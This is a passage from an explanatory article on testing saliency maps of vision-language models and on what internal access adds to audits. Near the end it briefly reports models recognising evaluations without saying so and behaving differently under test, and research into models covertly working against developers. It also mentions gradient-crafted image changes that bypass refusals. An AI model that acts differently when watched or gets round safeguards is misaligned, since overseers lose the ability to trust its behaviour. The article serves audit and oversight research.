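Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the street photo 90% of the time and to a blank image 20% of the time. The user hides the map's top 1, 2, 4 and 8 of 16 regions, and the rate of "Yes" falls to 50%, 35%, 25% and 20%. When the user hides the same numbers of regions in random order, it falls to 88%, 84%, 75% and 50%. The average rescaled share is 0.18 for the map and 0.78 for the random order, so the map's top regions matter to the answer. If the original and blank rates were 90% and 85%, the formula would divide by 0.05 and the result would be mostly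 noise. This is another reason to test the blank image first.

*AnswerMap* measured one point of such a curve by counting changed answers, so anyone with access only to a model's text output could run the same test. Its own mapping method shows the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the photo at a time, asks whether the strip contains the thing in question, and reads the probability of "yes". Each cell's score is the product of the probabilities for its row and column, so an 8×8 map takes 16 questions. The table shows how often correct answers changed after the test removed each map's eight top-ranked cells, an eighth of the image.

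| Map | Text in photos, grey fill | Text in photos, blur | Everyday scenes, grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Attention weights, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention weights traced through all layers | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

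The comparison with random cells is the most informative result. On everyday scenes, *AnswerMap*'s cells changed 22.4% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random cells, while both attention maps did worse than random cells. The rates may be lower for these scenes because the models could often infer the answer from what was left of the image. The test included only answers that were initially correct, so it provides no evidence about maps of mistakes, which users often care about most.

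A good deletion score doesn't prove that a map contains information about the model. *GLIMPSE* ran the deletion and insertion tests on maps of where people had looked when answering the same questions. These human maps were made without using the model, yet they beat *GLIMPSE*'s own maps at every point. At 30% of the image, the human maps scored 0.589 on deletion and 0.502 on insertion, against 0.617 and 0.424. One explanation is that the model, an open one from the Qwen family, relied on much the same regions as people. If so, the tests scored the human maps correctly, but a method could then score well just by finding whatever is relevant to the question. For a closed model, the user can check this by using a segmentation tool to outline the object mentioned in the question and running the same test on the outline. A map that doesn't beat the outline gives the user no new information about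 the model.

### Planting the evidence

In an ordinary photo, the user doesn't know which region the model used. Planted evidence avoids this problem by putting the only usable clue in a known place. For example, the user might paste a small card with a random three-digit number into a photo and ask what the number is. Nothing else in the photo reveals the number, so a faithful map has to highlight the card.

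Here is an invented example as an illustration. A user divides each photo into 16 regions, makes 40 photos with a card in one region, and maps the model's answer to each. The map ranks the correct region first in 30 photos. That is a hit rate of 75%, against 6.25% by chance, which would be two or three photos. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

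With p = 0.75, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The method clearly works far better than chance, but its top region is still wrong in about 14% to 40% of such photos. This justifies no more confidence than that in a single map, and perhaps less, because a numbered card is easier to find than most real evidence.

The cards should appear about equally often in every region, because if most were near the middle, a map that always highlights the center would also do well. Adding a second card allows two more tests. In the first, each photo has a red card and a blue card and the question is about the red one, which tests whether the map highlights the relevant card or just any card. In the second, both cards show the same number, so hiding either one alone changes nothing, as with the two stop signs. This tests whether the method can handle duplicated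 evidence.

The test also requires checking that the model uses the clue. Zhang balanced one set of shape pictures so that only the overlap revealed which shape was in front, not a shape's size or its height in the picture. Four of seven small open models chose the lower shape as the closer one in 85–96% of their answers, and were right 52–64% of the time. If a map of those answers highlighted the overlap, it would look correct but be unfaithful. The six closed models did use the overlap. Swapping in the twin changed the answers by at least 99 points for five of them and by 81 for DeepSeek. Making a twin of each planted photo, with a different number on the card, provides the same check.

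When the map highlights something other than the planted clue, the method isn't necessarily at fault. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values, LIME and several other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical relation to the correct answer. Tests that change pixels can do the same. For example, a model asked to name the red card might judge colours by comparing them with the wall behind. The wall doesn't reveal which card is red, but hiding it may still change the answer. The review counts such scores against the methods, but a high score for the wall would be right for a user who wants to know what influenced the answer. It is therefore worth hiding the unexpected region to see whether the answer changes before recording a miss.

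### Rehearsing on an open model

The last test is to run the procedure on an open model, using only its written answers, and compare the resulting map with the model's internals. Researchers can block the path from the image to the answer inside an open model without painting over any pixels, so this check doesn't share the weaknesses of masks.

Zhang ran an experiment of this kind on seven open models answering questions about shapes. Blocking all text after the image from drawing on it changed 27–54% of the answers the models gave directly. When the model had first written out its reasoning, with the conclusion removed, the same block changed only 2–9% of answers. Blocking the last spatial statement in that reasoning changed 10–24%. A user rehearsing an outside test on these models should therefore find that the image matters much less once the reasoning is fixed, and a large effect there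 would mean the test is faulty.

Success on an open model supports the method, but it is only indirect evidence that a map of the closed model is faithful. *AnswerMap* ran its tests on four open models, so they don't cover the maps of GPT-6 Sol that it made through the API. Even models that differ very little can give different maps. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, trained models on the same data and task from different random starting points. All performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The user can check for such differences by running the planted cards on both models. A hit rate of 75% on the open model and 30% on the closed one would show that the open-model test was a poor guide to the closed model.

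### Tests that repeat the method

If a user makes a map by covering squares with grey, testing it by covering the top-ranked squares with grey largely repeats the same experiment. If the model mistakes a grey square over the pedestrian for a parked van and changes its answer, the map will highlight the pedestrian and the deletion test will confirm it. Both results are wrong because the grey square itself changed the answer. EAGLE's built-in advantage on deletion and insertion is a similar problem.

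The user can make the test more independent of the map by changing the fill, for example from grey to blur or an inpainted background, and by drawing the regions differently. The test also needs new replies from the model. When replies are noisy, the top-ranked region often ranks first partly by chance, so scoring it on the replies used to rank it would overstate its effect.

How much this matters varies. In *AnswerMap*'s comparison, the method that hid one cell at a time used the same grid and grey fill as the deletion test, but it still scored worse than *AnswerMap*, which hides nothing inside the photo. On text in photos, switching the test from grey to blur changed each method's result by at most 1.3 points. The choice may matter less for text than for other content, though, because grey and blur both make text unreadable and neither is likely to suggest a different word.

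*AnswerMap*'s other main test is more circular. It checks whether the map is bright where the model points when asked to locate the object, but the map comes from asking the same model whether that object is in each strip. Good agreement means that the model gives consistent answers about where the object is, not that the object's location influenced an answer to some other question. The deletion test is better evidence of that influence.

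### Why agreement with people can penalise a good map

Comparing a map with human attention measures plausibility. *GLIMPSE* explains that a faithful map can do poorly on this comparison because the model may have used evidence that people overlook. In one example, the model correctly identified a clay tennis court. People had looked at the player, while the map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another, the model correctly said that the people in a boat were rowing backward. People had looked at the boat, while the map highlighted the oars and the splash.

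The model may also have made a mistake. When asked which sex used a restroom, it answered that both did. The map highlighted the sinks instead of the urinal, which would have revealed the answer. If the sinks caused the error, a faithful map should highlight them, even though doing so lowers its score for agreement with people who looked at the urinal.

An explanation that fits the mistake is plausible, but it still needs testing. Hiding the sinks and asking again would show whether they influenced the answer. *GLIMPSE* doesn't report such a test for this example. It also compares versions of its method, with different settings or with components removed, only by their agreement with people, which is odd given its argument that low agreement can be misleading.

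### When methods disagree

Two methods can give different maps of the same answer. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, deleting the highest-ranked eighth of the image changed between 9.5% and 53.4% of answers about text, depending on the map. The maps must often have highlighted different places.

*GLIMPSE* found disagreement even between two versions of one method. When it combined attention with gradients across all layers of the model, the maps had a rank correlation of −0.153 with human attention. Using only the last 12 layers raised this to 0.171. *GLIMPSE*'s own maps reached 0.250, whereas Xing and colleagues had reported about −0.2 with their method. *GLIMPSE* concludes that VLMs look at images more like people do than the earlier result suggested. That comparison is weak because the two studies used different models and perhaps different images. The change from −0.153 to 0.171 is more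 informative because the model and the images stayed the same, and it shows that the choice of layers can affect whether a model appears to look where people look.

Some disagreement between two methods is only noise, and repeated maps from each method can be used to estimate how much. If two runs of one method correlate at r₁ and two runs of the other correlate at r₂, the correlation between the methods will be at most about √(r₁r₂), even if they measure exactly the same thing. For example, if r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between the methods is about 0.5.

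In other cases the methods measure different things. Hiding one region at a time gave the two identical stop signs different scores from those given by Shapley values, although both calculations were correct. *AnswerMap* measures whether a strip is enough for the model to recognise something, while hiding a cell measures whether the model needs that cell when it can see the rest of the photo. An average of such maps measures neither, so comparing where they differ is more useful. If one map highlights the sign and the other the brake lights, the user can hide each separately, then both together, and check whether the answer changes.

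### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions, however precisely the user computes the scores. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline:

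Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here φ_j is the score of feature j, x is the input, and the baseline might be a black image or a collection of other images. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, are complete and linear. Hiding one region at a time isn't complete, because in the two-sign photo its scores add up to 0, although the signs together raised the rate of "stop" by 80 points.

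The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies further away. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

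Suppose, for example, that the only feature is the brightness of the car's brake lights, which is 0.7 in the photo and 0 in the baseline. Model A answers "Yes" 10% of the time at 0, 90% at 0.7 and 95% at 0.8. Model B answers "Yes" 10%, 90% and 85% of the time at the same values. Completeness requires a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both, so the user can't tell from the score whether slightly brighter lights would make "Yes" more or less likely. Model C answers "Yes" 90% of the time at both 0 and 0.7, but only 40% at 0.6. Its score is zero, although a small change in brightness has a large effect.

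Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any score and any behaviour near the input, the class contains a model that has both. They then treat the user as someone running a test to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those that respond to a feature and those that don't. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing one that doesn't, each in the worst case. For any test that uses only the scores,

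specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 and 0.5. The result applies to conclusions about whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature, and about whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. A Shapley map may still be correct, but it can't justify these conclusions without further knowledge of the model.

The worst case can also be common. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction in a quarter to a half of cases. When they trained small networks on real data, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients were all close to guessing on three image collections. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiments treated single pixels as features,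 so they are weaker evidence about maps of whole objects.

The theorem doesn't directly cover maps whose regions are either visible or hidden, because its proof needs features with more than a few possible values. Such a map may still mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of a smaller change, such as a faded sign. A Shapley value also doesn't reliably predict the effect of hiding a region, as in the example of the two signs.

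The way out is to choose a narrower question and test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for detecting whether the output responds to a feature. Assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. If the user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and looks for a change in the output larger than ε, the specificity is 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

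With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 tries for ten pixels that can all vary separately.

The theorem doesn't apply to the direct test because the user observes the model's output for the changed input instead of inferring it from a summary that mixes in other inputs. Asking a narrow question also keeps the number of queries down. Testing whether the model answers "Yes" less often when a blank plate replaces the stop sign takes two versions of the photo and enough repeats to compare the rates, whereas no single test can establish what the model attended to. The result applies only to that photo, question and edit, so a user who also wants to know about a faded sign has to fade the sign and query the model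 again.

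## What access to the model's internals would add

An outside test can show that hiding the stop sign makes a closed model answer "Yes" less often, but not how information about the sign travelled through the model, or whether the model detected something else in the photo that didn't affect the answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate both questions, but they can still draw wrong conclusions because internal values also need interpreting.

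### Following the stop sign through the layers

Suppose a researcher runs the street photo through an open model twice, once intact and once with the sign hidden, and saves the vectors from every layer. They then run the photo with the hidden sign again, but at one layer they replace some of the vectors with those from the intact run. Researchers call this activation patching. If p is the probability of "Yes", the share of the sign's effect that the replaced vectors bring back is

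restored = (p_patched − p_hidden) / (p_intact − p_hidden)

Say that p is 0.95 for the intact photo and 0.60 with the sign hidden. Replacing the vectors at the sign's visual tokens in layer 5 raises p to 0.92, which recovers 91% of the drop. In layer 25, the same replacement raises p only to 0.62, but replacing the vector at the last word of the question raises it to 0.94. The model must have copied the information about the sign from the visual tokens into the text somewhere between those layers. A test without access to the internals can measure only the total drop of 0.35.

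Patching tests for causation because the researcher changes one internal value and leaves the rest of that layer alone. Like masking, though, it may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, because the patched layer combines vectors from two different runs.

Access to gradients would mostly save work. One backward pass through an open model measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in every pixel. Without that access, adding noise to the image would give only a poor estimate of this sensitivity.

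Activations can also reveal information that the model encoded but didn't use. If hiding the brake lights leaves the answer unchanged, an outsider can't tell whether the model failed to encode them or encoded them without using them. A researcher with access to the activations can train a simple classifier on them to detect the brake lights. The study that blurred relevant regions used similar classifiers, which detected the blur far more often than the models' answers changed.

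*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that puts activations into words. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description must carry. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model had identified its situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. The case studies come from safety audits. A similar tool might show whether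 a VLM had registered the brake lights before it cited the stop sign in its explanation, but the tool's description would need testing, as a self-report does.

### Attention on the right evidence and a wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used internal access to ask whether VLMs give wrong answers because they miss the evidence. They first measured how much attention each text token and each image token received in every layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B, compared with the average for the whole input. Text tokens received more than image tokens in every layer, but the image's share grew in the deeper layers.

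Where the model attended also changed from layer to layer. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions, which in the examples matched the evidence people had marked. Liu and colleagues then compared correct and incorrect answers on VisualCOT, a collection of questions with marked evidence. In several model families, the deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong.

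In one case, a model connected the brand name "Logitech" with the phrase "nano receiver", although the picture didn't support the link. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two often appear together in training text, and that this association outweighed the image. An attention map of that answer would look fine to a user and wouldn't show the cause of the mistake.

However, attention weights can't establish "seeing", because they show which positions the model drew on but not what it took from them. A model that attended to the right word on a label but misread its letters could produce the same map as one that read the word correctly and ignored it. Patching, or a classifier trained to recover the correct answer from the activations, could distinguish these cases.

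Even with full access, the attention map depends heavily on which layers are used. Liu and colleagues measured how well the attention from several choices of layers picked out the marked patches. Scores are AUROC in percent, where random guessing scores 50. The last row uses the 10% of layers that had scored best on a small set of examples with marked evidence.

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
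|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| First half | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| Second half | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| Best tenth, chosen with labelled examples | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

The same weights in the larger Qwen model can therefore yield a map that is barely better than guessing or one that is fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues picked the layers in the best row for their agreement with people, so that row measures plausibility.

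Liu and colleagues also used the attention maps to darken the parts of each image that received less attention, then asked the question again. Across eight models and four sets of questions about documents and text in photos, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence changed that share by less than one point in either direction. They conclude that the models had located the evidence but failed to use it.

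That conclusion is weaker for half of the models. Because of a memory problem, the researchers prepared the images for the two LLaVA-NeXT and two InternVL3.5 models using Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead of the models' own. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, therefore came from another model's attention map. It shows that the highlighted text was useful to LLaVA, which might never have located it alone. The other four models, which received images highlighted with attention from their own families, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

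### Maps from similarity and maps from attention

Some maps made from internals don't use attention weights. ColPali, a model that searches scanned documents, comes with a heatmap of the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and the vector for a word in the query. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, argue that these maps can mislead. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, a high score needn't mean that the evidence is in that patch. The measure also leaves out the model's output, so a patch can score high without affecting the decision. ColPali's similarities are more closely tied to its output than this suggests, because it ranks pages by adding up the highest similarity for each word of the query. In a model that writes text, such as Gemma 3, no such sum links the similarities to the answer.

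To test the maps, Zimmermann and Boussard generated grid images with one special square in a known position. In the simplest set, the special square was black and the others were white. In the next three sets, the special square held a word, and the other squares were first blank, then held a different word, and finally held unrelated text. The grids lined up exactly with each model's patches, and the special square appeared in every position. They tested ColPali, a similar search model called ColQwen, and Gemma 3 4B, with 20 runs for each setting.

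On the simplest images, which showed a black square on white, the brightest patch of ColPali's map never coincided with the square. ColQwen's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the square's position, with a bias towards the bottom left. ColPali failed partly because of an O-shaped area near the bottom-left corner, which the researchers traced to a fault in its image embeddings. The search models did better on images that looked more like real pages, so the simplest images may have been an unfair test for models trained on documents.

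The wording of the distractors also affected the target's rank. When the other squares held a word related in meaning to the target, ColPali and ColQwen ranked the target slightly lower (by 0.03 and 0.09), while Gemma ranked it higher (by 0.14), on a scale from 0 (top rank) to 1 (bottom rank).

These results apply to similarity maps, so they aren't evidence against maps from attention weights. Zimmermann and Boussard list attention and gradients among the better alternatives, although they cite work showing that attention often fails to reflect what mattered to the output. *GLIMPSE* describes raw attention maps as lacking a strong causal relationship to the output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, found attention alone unreliable for telling hallucinated answers from correct ones, and combined it with gradients.

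Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) report a more favourable result for chart reading in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They add up a language model's attention to the visual tokens over all heads and layers, then draw the result on the encoder's patch grid. This gives a separate map for each token of the answer and needs no gradients. They report that a deletion test validates the maps' causal faithfulness.

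The finding is compatible with the poor results for attention elsewhere. A chart's evidence tends to be in one place, such as a bar or an axis label, and the model often can't guess it from the rest of the picture. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, attention maps similarly beat random regions on text in photos but not on everyday scenes. Combining layers may also help. In deletion and insertion tests on LLaVA-1.5, *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) found that relevance maps combining attention from all layers were more stable than single-layer maps, and often better, but it used only eight samples.

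Human gaze maps have also done well on deletion tests, so passing such a test doesn't show that the regions matter because of the attention weights.

### Whether outside tests are enough for an audit

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argue that auditors who can use weights, activations and gradients can attack a model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests. They say auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

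In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to evaluations that start only once the model is finished, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo is also concerned that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. That could affect image explanations, because a street photo with a grey square over the stop sign looks very much like a test.

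Others think that testing what a system does is more useful than explaining it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) defend this view for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They recommend rigorous validation, including on data from outside the setting where the model was developed, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. They point out that a heatmap on an X-ray shows which region was important but not what in that region the model used. On this view, a model's error rate on similar patients is better evidence than a picture of its attention, because doctors and patients deal with the model's behaviour.

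The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A delivery company that wants to know whether a VLM reads house numbers correctly needs a large test on its own photos, but no access to the model's internals. An investigator looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to test for has a harder task, because an outside test covers only the inputs someone chose. The street model that relies on brake lights would pass every test in which the lights and the sign appear together. A twin photo with the sign but no brake lights would expose this without internal access, but someone has to think of making that photo, and examining the internals can help them do so.

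### Why providers keep their models closed

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its technical report (2023), citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". A competitor with the weights would have the whole product without paying for its training. Even token probabilities can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than 20 dollars.

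The safety reason is that people with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the provider can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. They can also use gradients to calculate small changes to an image that make the model follow instructions it would normally refuse.

These reasons apply more strongly to releasing weights than to returning a coarse heatmap with each answer. A heatmap of a few hundred numbers would reveal much less, though a competitor who collected millions of them could train a model to imitate the original. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise in which auditors run their analyses on a model without receiving its weights, under technical, physical and legal safeguards.

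### Who can look inside now

A provider's own researchers have the fullest access. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar turn towards practical problems by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

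Anthropic's team says its priorities are monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise. The team doesn't list explaining answers about images. Its tools might transfer to that task, but customers can't request a map of what the model attended to.

The other route is for outside assessors to work within a company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI has published about these organisations' work, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms.

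| Assessor | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Goodfire | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform | Monitoring and debugging training runs, alignment |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests may have missed |
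| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, past transcripts | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations work |

None of the four focuses on image explanations. Goodfire comes closest in method because its researchers analyse internals, but their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. With Transluce's access to raw reasoning, an assessor could check whether a model had written about the stop sign before answering "Yes", which outsiders cannot do.

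The access is limited in other ways. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of intellectual property. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

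Critics told NPR that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time.

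An assessor with access to a closed model's internals could use masking to map what the model attends to, compare the maps with the results of patching inside the same model, and publish how often the two agree. Users without that access would then have an error rate for the model they use, instead of one measured on an open model.

### What EU law requires

European law can limit secrecy about automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, a person has the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month following an automated credit check.

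The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it.

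Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams. Article 86 falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as 2 December 2027, and the right may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

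A saliency map alone would probably not satisfy either law. Suppose a university uses a closed VLM to check webcam photos from an exam, and cancels a student's result because of its report. The student can't learn from a bright spot over their hand what object the model identified there, what rule the university applied, or whether a person reviewed the case. A tested statement would be closer to what the court described, for example that the model no longer reports cheating when someone edits a calculator out of the photo.

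The university can produce that statement with text-only access. This matters because Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the university, to give the student an explanation, and the university may know no more about the model's internals than the student does.
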